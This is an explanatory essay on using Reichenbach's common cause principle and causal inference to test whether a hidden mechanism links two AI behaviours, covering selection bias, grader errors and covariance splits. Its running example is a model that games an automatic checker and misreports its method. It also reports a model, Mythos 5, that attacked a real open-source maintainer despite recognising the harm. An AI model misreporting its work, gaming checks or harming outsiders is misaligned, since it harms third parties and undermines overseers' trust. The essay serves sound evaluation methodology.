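# Inferring a hidden shared cause from the joint statistics of two AI behaviours

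## What does the common cause principle say, and how would it apply to two behaviours of a model?

Under the common cause principle, if two things happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then something earlier causes both. Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), a German-born philosopher of science, set out the principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes his examples. When two lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a burned-out fuse. Two geysers that spout at irregular times but always together suggest a shared underground reservoir of hot water.

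Reichenbach wanted to define causation in terms of probability, and then the direction of time in terms of causation. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, judges that larger project unsound. But Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, still calls the common cause principle central to causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data.

People who evaluate AI models see the same kind of coincidence. An evaluator scores several behaviours across a large set of prompts and finds that a capability and a worrying tendency appear in the same answers far more often than chance would predict. Reichenbach's principle supports, within limits, the conclusion that one hidden mechanism inside the model produces both.

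### The principle and its four conditions

Two events A and B are positively correlated when P(A and B), the probability that both occur, is greater than P(A) × P(B), which is what it would be if they were independent. Resemblance is not correlation in this sense. Human hands and bat wings have similar bones because humans and bats share an ancestor, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that inferring the ancestor from the similarity does not use the principle, because it involves no probabilities. Similarly, two behaviours of a model may both look devious without being correlated.

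On the usual reading, the principle is that if A and B are correlated, then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. (The three-way wording is an interpretation. Glymour adopts it from the philosopher Elliott Sober as what Reichenbach intended but did not write.) An event like C is a common cause, and Reichenbach gave four conditions for it. The upright bar means "given":

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
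- P(A and B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

The two equations express what Reichenbach called screening off. A and B are independent among the cases where C occurred, and also among the cases where it did not. Once someone knows whether C happened, learning about B doesn't help them guess A. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict one if they already know that the air pressure has dropped. The two inequalities mean that C makes each effect more likely.

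Together these conditions imply that A and B are positively correlated, and the proof is short enough to give in full. Let c be the probability of C. Let a₁ be the probability of A when C is present and a₀ its probability when C is absent, and define b₁ and b₀ likewise for B. Then:

- P(A) = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀
- P(B) = c·b₁ + (1 − c)·b₀
- P(A and B) = c·a₁b₁ + (1 − c)·a₀b₀

Only the last line uses screening off, which is what allows a₁ and b₁ to be multiplied together. Now subtract P(A) × P(B) from P(A and B). Every term that survives contains c(1 − c), and the rest factorises:

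P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

All the factors on the right are positive, so the left side is positive, and A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

If C is always present, then 1 − c is zero and the correlation vanishes, so a common cause must be present in some cases and absent in others. A trait that a model carries into every prompt therefore cannot explain why misreporting goes with success on some prompts and not on others, however much the trait contributes to each behaviour. Given a positive correlation and screening off, the differences a₁ − a₀ and b₁ − b₀ must be either both positive or both negative, and if they are negative, swapping the names of C and not-C makes them positive. *The most likely common cause* (2023) reports that critics of Reichenbach's list regard the two inequalities as redundant for this reason.

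The formula also shows that a weak common cause cannot produce a strong correlation. The excess of A-with-C over chance is c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀), and the excess of A-with-B is that quantity multiplied by b₁ − b₀, which is at most one. C must therefore be correlated with each effect at least as strongly as the effects are correlated with each other, a result Hofer-Szabó credits to Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti.

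### The theatre troupe

Reichenbach's best-known example concerns actors who fall ill with food poisoning. He gave no figures, but Hitchcock and Rédei (2020) supply some in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*. A leading man and a leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. On those nights each actor falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1.

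Over 1,000 nights, the food is tainted on 100, and both actors fall ill on 64 of those (0.8 × 0.8). On the 900 clean nights, both fall ill on 9 (0.1 × 0.1). Both are therefore ill on 73 nights, a probability of 0.073. Each actor is ill on 17% of all nights, so if their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 29 nights, a probability of 0.0289 (0.17 × 0.17). The difference between the two probabilities is 0.0441, which matches the formula's 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7.

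Suppose both actors are ill tonight. They probably ate tainted food, since the food was tainted on 64 of the 73 nights when both were ill, or about 88%. On the other 9 nights the food was fine and the actors fell ill for separate reasons. Hitchcock and Rédei conclude that a correlation supports a cause of a certain type (tainted food sometimes makes both actors ill) but does not establish that the cause acted on a given occasion. The 88% is specific to this example. Reichenbach's conditions put no upper limit on the share of joint occurrences that happen without C, as *Common Confusions* notes; with a rarer or weaker poison, most of the double illnesses could be coincidences. Similarly, an evaluator who has good evidence of a hidden cause across a thousand prompts still cannot establish that the cause was at work in any one transcript.

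### From one cause to many

A common cause often can't be described as a single event that is either present or absent. Arntzenius, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, describes two commuters who don't know each other, both of whom dislike full trains and like dining cars. Whether one takes the 8 a.m. train is correlated with whether the other does. Knowing that the train is full does not remove the correlation, because the dining car still influences them both. The correlation disappears only within each of the four combinations of full or not full, dining car or no dining car. *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) therefore attributes screening off to the "complete common cause", the union of all the common causes. If an evaluator finds a shared cause and some correlation remains after accounting for it, the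 cause may still be real but be one of several.

The causal Markov condition, which underlies most modern work on causal inference, extends the idea to any number of variables. It applies to a diagram with no loops, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The condition is that once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, no other variable in the diagram carries further information about it, except those downstream of it. Reichenbach's principle is a special case: if two variables are correlated and neither influences the other, the diagram must contain common causes of both, and these jointly screen off the correlation. The condition holds only if the diagram includes every common cause of the variables in it, a property known as causal sufficiency. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, imagines a study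 of anxiety and high blood pressure that leaves out social class. If class produces both, the correlation in the data looks the same as if anxiety raised blood pressure directly. A table of two behaviours of an AI model has the same gap whenever they share a hidden cause, meaning one that nobody measured. Statisticians call such a cause a latent variable or a latent confounder.

### Two behaviours in 1,000 prompts

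From here on, we use an invented example in which an evaluator gives a model 1,000 prompts, each asking it to do a task and explain how it did it. The model solves the task in 400 cases (A), misreports how it worked in 300 (B), and does both in 200. If A and B were independent, we would expect the model to solve the task in 40% of the 300 cases it misreports, or 120. The table gives the joint frequencies, with the counts expected under independence in brackets.

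| | Misreports its method (B) | Reports it accurately | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task (A) | 200 (120) | 200 (280) | 400 |
| Fails the task | 100 (180) | 500 (420) | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The model misreports in half of its successes but only a sixth of its failures. With these totals, and if the prompts are independent, chance would typically move the joint count about 7 above or below 120. The observed count is 80 above 120, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

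So the principle applies, and each of its three branches offers a plausible explanation. Solving the task might lead to the misreport, if the model writes a tidy account of how it reached an answer when it has one but only lists what it tried when it fails. B could instead influence A, if the model writes its account first and bases its answer on it. Or the two could have a common cause. For example, on some prompts the model might detect that a shortcut will satisfy the automatic checker, which makes it more likely both to pass and to describe honest work that it did not do. An evaluator who suspects a hidden mechanism is thinking of this kind of common cause, but the table fits all three explanations equally well. It also fits several more mundane ones, including selection bias, which Price treats as the most familiar exception to the principle.

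The probabilities depend on both the model and the prompt set. Reichenbach understood a probability as a frequency within some reference class, but Glymour remarks that he did not discuss in this book how to choose the class, so the evaluator has to choose it. If the evaluator adds another 1,000 prompts on which the model neither solves the task nor misreports, the number of joint cases expected under independence falls to 60, while the observed number stays at 200. The excess grows from 80 to 140 even though the model hasn't changed.

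### Three claims about a hidden cause

"A hidden mechanism links solving and misreporting" could mean that some hidden cause exists. It could also mean that the cause has a certain frequency and strength, for instance that it is active on a fifth of prompts and triples the rate of misreporting. Or it could mean that the cause is a particular mechanism inside the model. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to report the third when the evidence supports only the first.

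Reichenbach's principle states that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, separate this metaphysical claim from the four conditions, which they treat as a method for describing the cause. They point out that either could be true without the other. The distinction matters because the conditions alone are very easy to satisfy. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (1999), in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, proved that one can always enlarge a probability model so that it contains an event meeting all four. An evaluator who finds a hypothetical C that reproduces the table therefore has almost no evidence that a hidden cause exists, and still has to rule out the other explanations.

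Claiming how often a shared cause occurs and how strongly it acts means assigning values to c, a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀. In the troupe example, we started with these values and calculated the rates of illness from them. An evaluator has to work backwards from the rates, and more than one set of values may fit. Suppose the food were tainted on 20% of nights instead of 10%, and made each actor ill with probability 0.59, against 0.065 on clean nights. Each actor would still be ill on 17% of nights, and both on 7.3%. Someone with only the illness records could not distinguish this poison from the stronger, rarer one, even though the probability that the food was tainted on a night when both actors are ill is now 95%, up from 88%.

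The missing property is called identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of what one observes fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) defines the term by reference to the true probabilities, which nobody observes directly, and sets aside the errors of finite samples. More prompts will help an evaluator who doubts that the joint rate is really 20%, but they can't distinguish between two hidden causes of different strength that imply the same joint rate. That takes a new kind of observation or an extra assumption, so identifiability depends on what one measures and what one is prepared to assume. Some facts about a cause can also be identifiable when others are not. Given a common cause of the kind Reichenbach described, the troupe's records establish that it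 raises both risks, but not by how much.

A particular mechanism is harder still to identify, because C in the conditions can be anything that sorts the cases in the right way. If the restaurant kitchen had an odd smell on exactly the nights when the food was tainted, the smell would come before the illness, screen off one actor's illness from the other's, and raise the probability of both, yet it would make nobody ill. Measuring C does not remove the difficulty either. If A and B are correlated and C screens them off, C may be their common cause, or it may be an intermediate step from A to B or from B to A. Papineau lists all three structures as open on that evidence. In the invented example, a measured internal state that screened off misreporting from success might have produced the success or resulted from it.

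## Which ordinary explanations must be ruled out before a hidden cause is inferred?

In the invented example, the model both solved the task and misreported its method on 80 more prompts than independence would predict. A hidden cause could explain that excess, but so could several ordinary ones. Solving the task may itself lead the model to misreport its method. The evaluator may have filtered the prompts, defined the two behaviours so that they overlap, or used a single grader whose mistakes affect both scores. The 1,000 prompts may be near-copies of a much smaller set of distinct prompts. A visible property of the prompts, such as their difficulty, may influence both behaviours.

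### Direct influence within an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If the solution always comes before the account of the method, and the model did not draft the account in earlier reasoning, the account cannot have influenced the solution. This rules out one of Reichenbach's three possible explanations for a correlation without an experiment.

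To test the opposite direction, the evaluator keeps the prompt, replaces the model's correct solution with a failed one from another run, and has the model write its account again. If the misreporting rate falls from one half (the rate among successes) to about one sixth (the rate among failures), the written solution explains the correlation. If the rate stays at one half, something else explains it.

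Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, use edits of this kind to study whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They build arithmetic problems for which a program can compute the correct answer to any edited version, so they know beforehand which answer the model should give if its answer depends on the edited step.

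Evidence of direct influence doesn't exclude a common cause. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (Allen, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) lists five causal explanations of a correlation instead of three, adding two mixed cases in which one variable influences the other and a common cause influences both. In a mixed case, the common cause does not screen off its effects from each other, because part of the correlation comes from the direct influence. The evaluator then has to determine how much of the excess remains after the edit has blocked that influence.

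### Selection bias

Discarding prompts that show neither behaviour can create a negative correlation between two independent behaviours. Suppose that each behaviour occurs independently on half of 1,000 prompts, so that 250 prompts show both, 250 show only the first, 250 show only the second, and 250 show neither. The evaluator discards the last group because it seems to hold nothing to study. Each behaviour now occurs on 500 of the remaining 750 prompts, a rate of 2/3. Independence would predict both behaviours on 4/9 of those prompts, or about 333, but only 250 (1/3) show both.

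A different filter can create a positive correlation. Suppose a model solves the task on half of 1,000 prompts and, independently, misreports its method on half. To save reviewers' time, the evaluator drops the 250 prompts that the model solved and reported accurately. Of the 750 left, the model solves 250 and misreports on 500. Every remaining success comes with a misreport, so the joint count is 250, where independence would give about 167. Anyone who received only the filtered data would see a link between solving the task and misreporting the method, although the filter produced it.

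The filter can act on the behaviours themselves or on anything they both influence, which epidemiologists call a collider. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes the case where a risk factor and a disease both affect who ends up in the sample. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, use the example of a car mechanic. A car starts only if its battery and its starter both work. Suppose each fails independently in 10% of cars. Among the 19% that won't start, about 53% have a dead battery, about 53% have a broken starter, and only 5% have both, whereas independence would predict 28%. The mechanic sees only the cars that won't start, and may not recognise that as a filter.

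Chen and colleagues prove a version of Reichenbach's principle that adds latent selection to his three possible sources of dependence. Latent selection is a filter that nobody recorded. Any combination of the four sources is also possible. The proof uses models in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise. They convert a model with a filter into one without a filter, while keeping the probabilities that hold among the cases that pass. In the diagram of the new model, a two-headed arrow between two variables can stand for an unmeasured common cause or for the filter. Dependence requires some arrow between the variables but doesn't determine which kind, so the data alone may look exactly the same whether there is a common cause or a filter.

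Selection can correlate even things that have no causes. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) pairs the successive digits of π with those of e and keeps only the positions that satisfy a chosen condition. The digits at those positions are correlated, although π and e have no causal connection.

In AI evaluation, a common filter is correctness. Some published analyses of written reasoning cover only the questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan measured what this does to a single rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer responds properly to an edit in its reasoning. For the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, the rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among correctly answered problems than among all of them. The gap was positive in all four of the model deployments they tested. It also obeys a simple identity:

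rate among correct answers − rate among all answers = [P(behaviour and correct) − P(behaviour) × P(correct)] / P(correct)

In the invented example, the right-hand side is (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.40 = 0.20, so an evaluator who keeps only the successes would find misreporting on 50% of prompts instead of 30%.

Pan and Pan attribute about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap to differences in the number of operations per problem, a rough measure of difficulty, and leave the rest unexplained. They also describe a collider that could arise in such data. If a model can reach a correct answer through either its written reasoning or a shortcut, keeping only correct answers can make the two routes correlated even if they were unrelated before. Their main runs showed no sign of shortcuts, so the collider remains theoretical.

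To check whether filtering produced the correlation, an evaluator can follow the cases from the first prompt to the final table, count those dropped at each step, and recompute the correlation with all of them restored. This doesn't work if the makers of a benchmark filtered the prompts before release, for example by keeping only those that an earlier model got wrong. The evaluator should then state that selection condition and make no claims about prompts that don't meet it.

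### Overlapping definitions

If a region A covers 10% of a board and lies wholly inside a region B that covers 20%, a dart thrown at random at the board lands in both 10% of the time, while independence would predict 2%. The throw causes both events, but knowing that it happened doesn't remove the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the common cause principle must apply only to distinct events, a requirement it takes from David Lewis's work on causation. Typing "Lew" and typing "Lewis" are not distinct, because the first is part of the second rather than a cause of it.

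Two behaviours can also be correlated because their definitions overlap. Suppose the rubric counts an answer as misreporting if it presents a solution without mentioning earlier failed attempts. Only an answer that contains a solution can meet this definition, so some of the correlation between solving and misreporting follows from the rubric's wording and would appear in any model.

It is hard to say exactly when two events are distinct enough for the principle to apply. Lewis's account excludes cases where one event logically entails the other or contains it in space and time, but two dartboard regions can overlap almost completely without either containing the other. Excluding all events that overlap heavily on a diagram where area represents probability would not work either, because any two strongly correlated events overlap this way, and those are the cases the principle is for.

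The evaluator can't tell from the counts whether the definitions link the two behaviours, so they have to check the definitions themselves. One test is to write a plausible answer for each of the four combinations of behaviours. If nobody can describe an answer that fails the task and still misreports as the rubric defines it, the definitions are linked. A stricter remedy is to score the two behaviours from separate evidence, judging success from the solution alone and misreporting by comparing the model's account with a log of what it did.

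### One grader for both behaviours

Now suppose that the definitions are distinct and the two behaviours are independent, each occurring in 20% of 1,000 answers. One grader scores both. On 100 answers, a feature unrelated to either behaviour, such as a slangy tone, misleads the grader into marking both as present, whatever the answer contains. The grader scores the other 900 correctly.

| | Marked for the first behaviour | Marked for the second | Marked for both |
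|---|---|---|---|
| 100 slangy answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 other answers | 180 | 180 | 36 |
| Total | 280 | 280 | 136 |

If the two marks were independent, 78 answers would be marked for both (0.28 × 0.28 × 1,000). The grader's errors produced the entire excess of 58. The slangy tone also satisfies all four of Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause, but it is a common cause of the two scores rather than of the behaviours themselves.

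If two graders each made as many mistakes, but independently of each other, the marks would occur together about 78 times and the correlation would disappear. The *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* notes this exception to the general rule that measurement error causes bias. Where there is no real effect, errors that are independent of each other and of the other variable's true value won't make one appear. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* separates errors that share a cause, like those in the table, from errors that arise when one variable affects the measurement of the other. A grader who reads the explanation less carefully after seeing that the answer passed would make the second kind of error. Hiding the result from the grader prevents this.

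Researchers who study human ratings have long known that a rater's overall impression affects scores that are meant to be separate, and call this the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for it in 12 language models that graded 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. After adjusting for the quality of each essay and the severity of each judge, the five scores from one judge still had an average correlation of 0.26, with judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the effect among six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Using human raters instead may not help, because when Sunkavalli compared the models with trained human raters on the same English essays, he found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo, though he regards the question as unresolved.

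*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that when a model grades several criteria in one call, its verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria on the list. When Qwen3-32B graded medical conversations both jointly and one criterion at a time, 89% of individual verdicts agreed, but every verdict agreed in only 36% of conversations. Random variation does not explain the changes, because repeating the same grading gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main runs to avoid halo effects.

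Giving each behaviour its own grader is safer, but two language models may make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items and were all wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With an average pairwise error correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The judges were all answering the same question, so the result only suggests that graders of two different behaviours would also fail on the same answers.

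More direct evidence that two measures can share a bias comes from *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), which studied how well measures of a model's uncertainty predict whether its answers are correct. Many of the uncertainty measures depend on the length of the answer, and so do several popular automatic measures of correctness, such as those that count words shared with a reference answer. Counting the tokens in an answer looked competitive as an uncertainty measure when correctness was scored in those ways, but it came last when a language model judged correctness. Of the correctness measures, the model-based judges agreed best with human labels for 450 answers.

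To test whether an automatic grader is creating the correlation between two behaviours, an evaluator can have people label a sample of the answers, with different people for each behaviour. If the correlation is much weaker in the human labels than in the grader's scores for the same answers, the grader is the likely source. It also helps to check whether the grader tends to misjudge both behaviours on the same answers.

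### Samples that are not independent

Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. Elliott Sober, in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), treats this as a counterexample to Reichenbach's common cause principle, because two quantities that both increase over time will be correlated even if they are causally independent. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, quotes Sober's view that each rise has its own causes.

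A common reply is that the example contains no correlation in Reichenbach's sense. His principle concerns probabilities, and frequencies are a good guide to probabilities only if the observations are independent draws from a stable source. The sea level in one year is close to the level in the year before, so three hundred years of data are not three hundred independent draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this defence could also exclude Reichenbach's own example of the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow. Sober thinks attempts to save the principle fail. The dispute hardly matters to an evaluator, since on either view the correlation is not evidence of a common cause.

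Successive versions of an AI model raise much the same problem as Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, which both rise over time without a shared cause. Suppose a developer releases ten versions, and a capability and a worrying tendency both rise steadily for unrelated reasons. The first five versions are below average on both measures and the last five are above average on both. Half of the versions are therefore high on both, when we would expect a quarter if the measures were independent. Testing more versions along the same trend only makes the false link look stronger. A better check is whether the versions with unusually large jumps in the capability also have unusually large jumps in the tendency.

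A change of judge can create a similar trend even when the model under test hasn't changed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and in every pair the severity shifted, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If an old judge flags each of two behaviours in 10% of answers, its replacement flags each in 30%, and the flags are independent within each judge's scores, then pooling equal numbers of answers from the two judges gives a joint rate of 5%. The expected rate is 4%, because each behaviour is flagged in 20% of the pooled answers. Analysing the two batches separately removes the excess.

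Near-duplicate prompts make coincidences look like solid findings, though they don't push the correlation in any particular direction. In the invented example, chance would typically move the joint count by about 7, so an excess of 80 seemed decisive. But suppose the evaluator made the 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 originals 20 times each, and the model behaves the same way on every rewording. Then 10 of the 50 originals show both behaviours, where 6 would be expected if the behaviours were independent. Chance would typically move that number by about 1.6, so the excess of 4 is still some evidence of a link, but far less than before. With 10 originals reworded 100 times each, only 2 originals would show both behaviours, compared with an expected 1.2. The evaluator can correct for this by grouping the rewordings and counting each original once.

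### Objections to the principle itself

Some philosophers argue that a common cause can fail to screen off its effects even when sampling and measurement are faultless. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage. Each run of the process has a 0.8 probability of producing the chemical, and whenever it does, it also releases a pollutant. The two therefore appear together in 80% of runs, but would do so in only 64% if they were independent. The process causes both substances and neither causes the other, yet knowing that the process ran leaves the correlation intact. If the process is genuinely random, conditioning on earlier events won't remove the correlation either.

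Glymour objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no such factory can be found. Cartwright does need a real factory if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but a coherent imaginary one is enough to refute it if it is meant to be true because of what causation is.

Conservation laws raise the same difficulty. When a 2 kg brick breaks in two, a 1.2 kg piece leaves a 0.8 kg piece, and if the break is truly random, no earlier event screens off one weight from the other. The best actual cases come from quantum physics, where experiments on pairs of separated particles have found correlations that, by Bell's theorem, no ordinary common cause can explain.

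Quantum correlations are not a concern for a language model because it runs on an ordinary computer. Its weights, the prompt and the random numbers that select each token determine its output. Allen and colleagues show why screening off holds in a deterministic system, where each effect is a function of the common cause and some further influences. If the further influences on one effect are independent of those on the other, the effects are independent once the common cause is known, because only the further influences can still vary.

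A token limit can make two behaviours correlate without a hidden shared cause. If a model always uses its full allowance of 1,000 tokens and divides it between a solution and an explanation, a longer solution means a shorter explanation, so the two lengths are negatively correlated. An evaluator can raise the limit to test whether it explains the correlation.

Cartwright's factory is the objection most likely to matter in practice, because one randomly sampled token can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Suppose that in a certain internal state, a model has an 80% chance of beginning its answer with a word that commits it to a shortcut. Answers that begin this way pass the checker and misreport the method, and other answers do neither. Within that state, the two behaviours occur together 80% of the time instead of the 64% that independence would predict, as in the factory. An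 evaluator who had measured the state might take the remaining correlation as a sign of a second hidden cause, but it comes from the opening word, which is visible in the transcript.

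## Does the correlation hold across prompts, repeated answers or models?

In the invented example, the model answered each of 1,000 prompts once. The correlation in the table could arise because the prompts the model tends to solve are also the ones on which it tends to misreport. It could also arise because, among repeated answers to the same prompt, the ones that solve the task tend to be the ones that misreport. When an evaluator compares several models, a correlation can also mean that models with higher success rates have higher misreporting rates. Any of these can hold without the others, and they suggest different kinds of cause.

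### Splitting the covariance

The quantity P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), which earlier sections called the excess over chance, is the covariance of A and B. For a given prompt x, let p(x) be the probability that an answer solves the task, q(x) the probability that it misreports, and r(x) the probability that a single answer does both. Averaging over the prompts gives the overall rates, so

covariance = mean of r(x) − [mean of p(x)] × [mean of q(x)]

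Now subtract the mean of p(x)q(x) and add it back:

covariance = mean of [r(x) − p(x)q(x)] + {mean of p(x)q(x) − [mean of p(x)] × [mean of q(x)]}

The first term is the average within-prompt covariance. It measures how much more often the two behaviours occur in the same answer than they would if they were independent given the prompt. The second term is the between-prompt covariance, which is positive when prompts with a high success rate also tend to have a high misreporting rate.

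Only something that differs between two answers to the same prompt can contribute to the within-prompt part. For a fixed model answering in plain text, that means the random choice of tokens. The last section gave an example, in which the opening word committed the model to a shortcut. A written solution can also contribute by directly influencing the account that follows it, because some answers contain a correct solution and others don't.

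The between-prompt covariance can reflect any property of the prompts, such as their difficulty, their subject or the presence of a shortcut, but it can also reflect a hidden mechanism inside the model. If the model detects a shortcut while reading the prompt, the detector is in the same state for every answer to that prompt, so its effect appears as a difference between prompts. Finding no within-prompt covariance therefore doesn't rule out a hidden mechanism, though it is evidence against one that switches on partway through an answer, after random sampling has begun.

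The split also depends on the sampling settings. If the evaluator always picks the model's most probable token, the model should give the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Each p(x) and q(x) is then 0 or 1, so the within-prompt part vanishes and the whole covariance lies between prompts, even though the weights are unchanged.

### Two families of prompts

Suppose the 1,000 prompts belong to two families of 500. In the first, the model solves the task with probability 0.72 and misreports with probability 0.55. In the second, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.05. Within each family the two behaviours are independent, so both occur in 39.6% of answers in the first family (0.72 × 0.55) and 0.4% in the second (0.08 × 0.05). The expected counts are:

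| | Solves and misreports | Only solves | Only misreports | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 198 | 162 | 77 | 63 |
| Second family | 2 | 38 | 23 | 437 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 |

The totals are the same as in the original table, but the covariance of 0.08 comes entirely from the difference between the families. In Reichenbach's terms, membership of the first family is a common cause with c = 1/2, and his formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.08.

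A uniform set of prompts, each with a success rate of 0.40, a misreporting rate of 0.30 and a joint rate of 0.20, could have produced the same totals. The between-prompt part of the covariance would then be zero and the within-prompt part would be 0.08. An evaluator with one answer per prompt and no labels for the families can't distinguish the two cases, even by adding more prompts of the same kind.

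The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the families and their rates stay the same, but only 32% of answers in the first family and none in the second show both behaviours, the overall joint count is 160, still well above the 120 expected under independence. Yet within each family the behaviours occur together less often than they would by chance, so reading the overall table as a fact about single answers would give the wrong direction.

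The explanation for the correlation also depends on how the families differ. An evaluator worried about a hidden mechanism would suspect that they differ in whether a shortcut would satisfy the automatic checker. But the first family might instead consist of routine arithmetic, which the model usually gets right and for which it has learned to recite a textbook method that it didn't use. Difficulty and familiarity would then explain the table, with no special connection inside the model between succeeding and misreporting.

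### Separate answers to the same prompt

Evaluators often score two behaviours in separate answers. They might have the model solve each task in one call, then start a fresh call with the same prompt and score how honestly the model describes its method in that second answer. For a fixed model, this design makes the within-prompt part of the correlation zero.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a model's policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the history of the interaction and any signal the model has that it is being tested. Two fresh calls with the same prompt and the same signals are independent draws from that distribution, so the probability that the first solves and the second misreports is p(x) × q(x), whatever happens inside the model. This holds only if the calls share nothing else. Independence can fail if the developer updates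 the model halfway through, or if an agent carries notes from one call to the next.

Under this design, the prompt and the weights together always screen off one behaviour from the other. This holds for any two behaviours, even those with no interesting connection, so it is no evidence of a shared mechanism. An evaluator wants to know whether something much simpler than the full prompt and billions of weights also screens them off. In the two-family example, a single yes-or-no fact about each prompt is enough.

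Simplicity alone is still too weak a test of a candidate cause. Suppose the evaluator groups prompts by the model's success rate on them. Within a group the success rate is constant, so it cannot vary with the misreporting rate, and success in one answer is independent of misreporting in another. The success rate is a single number that screens off the two behaviours for every model and every set of prompts, but nobody would call it the cause of the misreports. A more informative candidate has only a few values and can be assessed without looking at either behaviour, for example by checking whether a shortcut exists.

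The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sampled two behaviours separately when it investigated an incident from July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI introduced the investigation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and gave the technical details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). The investigators condensed the transcript into a summary that ended just before the malicious submission, then added up to 16 clarifications, most of which indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some samples, the model resumed the task from the edited summary, with simulated responses to its actions. In others, the investigators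 gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

As the number of clarifications rose, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person. Its rate of attack stayed the same, and with all 16 clarifications it still went on with the attack in every run. Because that rate was constant, it had no covariance with the answers across contexts. The answers and the attacks were sampled separately, so they had no covariance within a context either. The model's stated judgement and its conduct were therefore essentially uncorrelated in this experiment.

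The design cannot show whether the two are linked within a single run. For example, a model that stops to consider the harm might be less likely to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' reasoning during the attacks and found explicit thoughts about harm in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Calculating a correlation would also require the share of non-attacking runs that contained such thoughts.

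### Estimating the two parts from repeated samples

Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate the split, provided the evaluator scores both behaviours in both answers. The evaluator first counts how often one answer shows both behaviours, which estimates the mean of r(x). They then count how often one answer solves the task while the other answer to the same prompt misreports. Because the two answers are independent once the prompt is fixed, this cross-answer rate estimates the mean of p(x)q(x). Therefore:

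- within-prompt part = same-answer rate − cross-answer rate
- between-prompt part = cross-answer rate − P(A) × P(B)

In the two-family example, the same-answer and cross-answer rates are both about 20%, so the within-prompt part of the covariance is zero. With the uniform prompts, the same-answer rate is again 20% but the cross-answer rate is 12%, and all of the covariance is within prompts. An evaluator with more than two answers per prompt can reduce the noise by averaging over every pair of different answers.

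Averaging each behaviour over the answers to a prompt and then correlating the averages doesn't fully remove the within-prompt part. With k answers per prompt, the covariance of the averages equals the between-prompt part plus 1/k of the within-prompt part. For the uniform prompts and five answers, this covariance would be 0.016 (0.08 / 5), although the prompts don't differ.

The correlation coefficient also depends on how many answers the evaluator averages for each prompt. In the two-family example, the true success and misreporting rates are perfectly correlated across prompts, because the same family is higher on both. But an evaluator who takes one answer per prompt will find a coefficient of about 0.36, because each yes-or-no answer is a noisy measure of the underlying rate. Averaging five answers per prompt raises it to about 0.73. This noise doesn't shrink the covariance, but two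 teams that report correlation coefficients for the same model and prompts could publish these two figures and appear to disagree.

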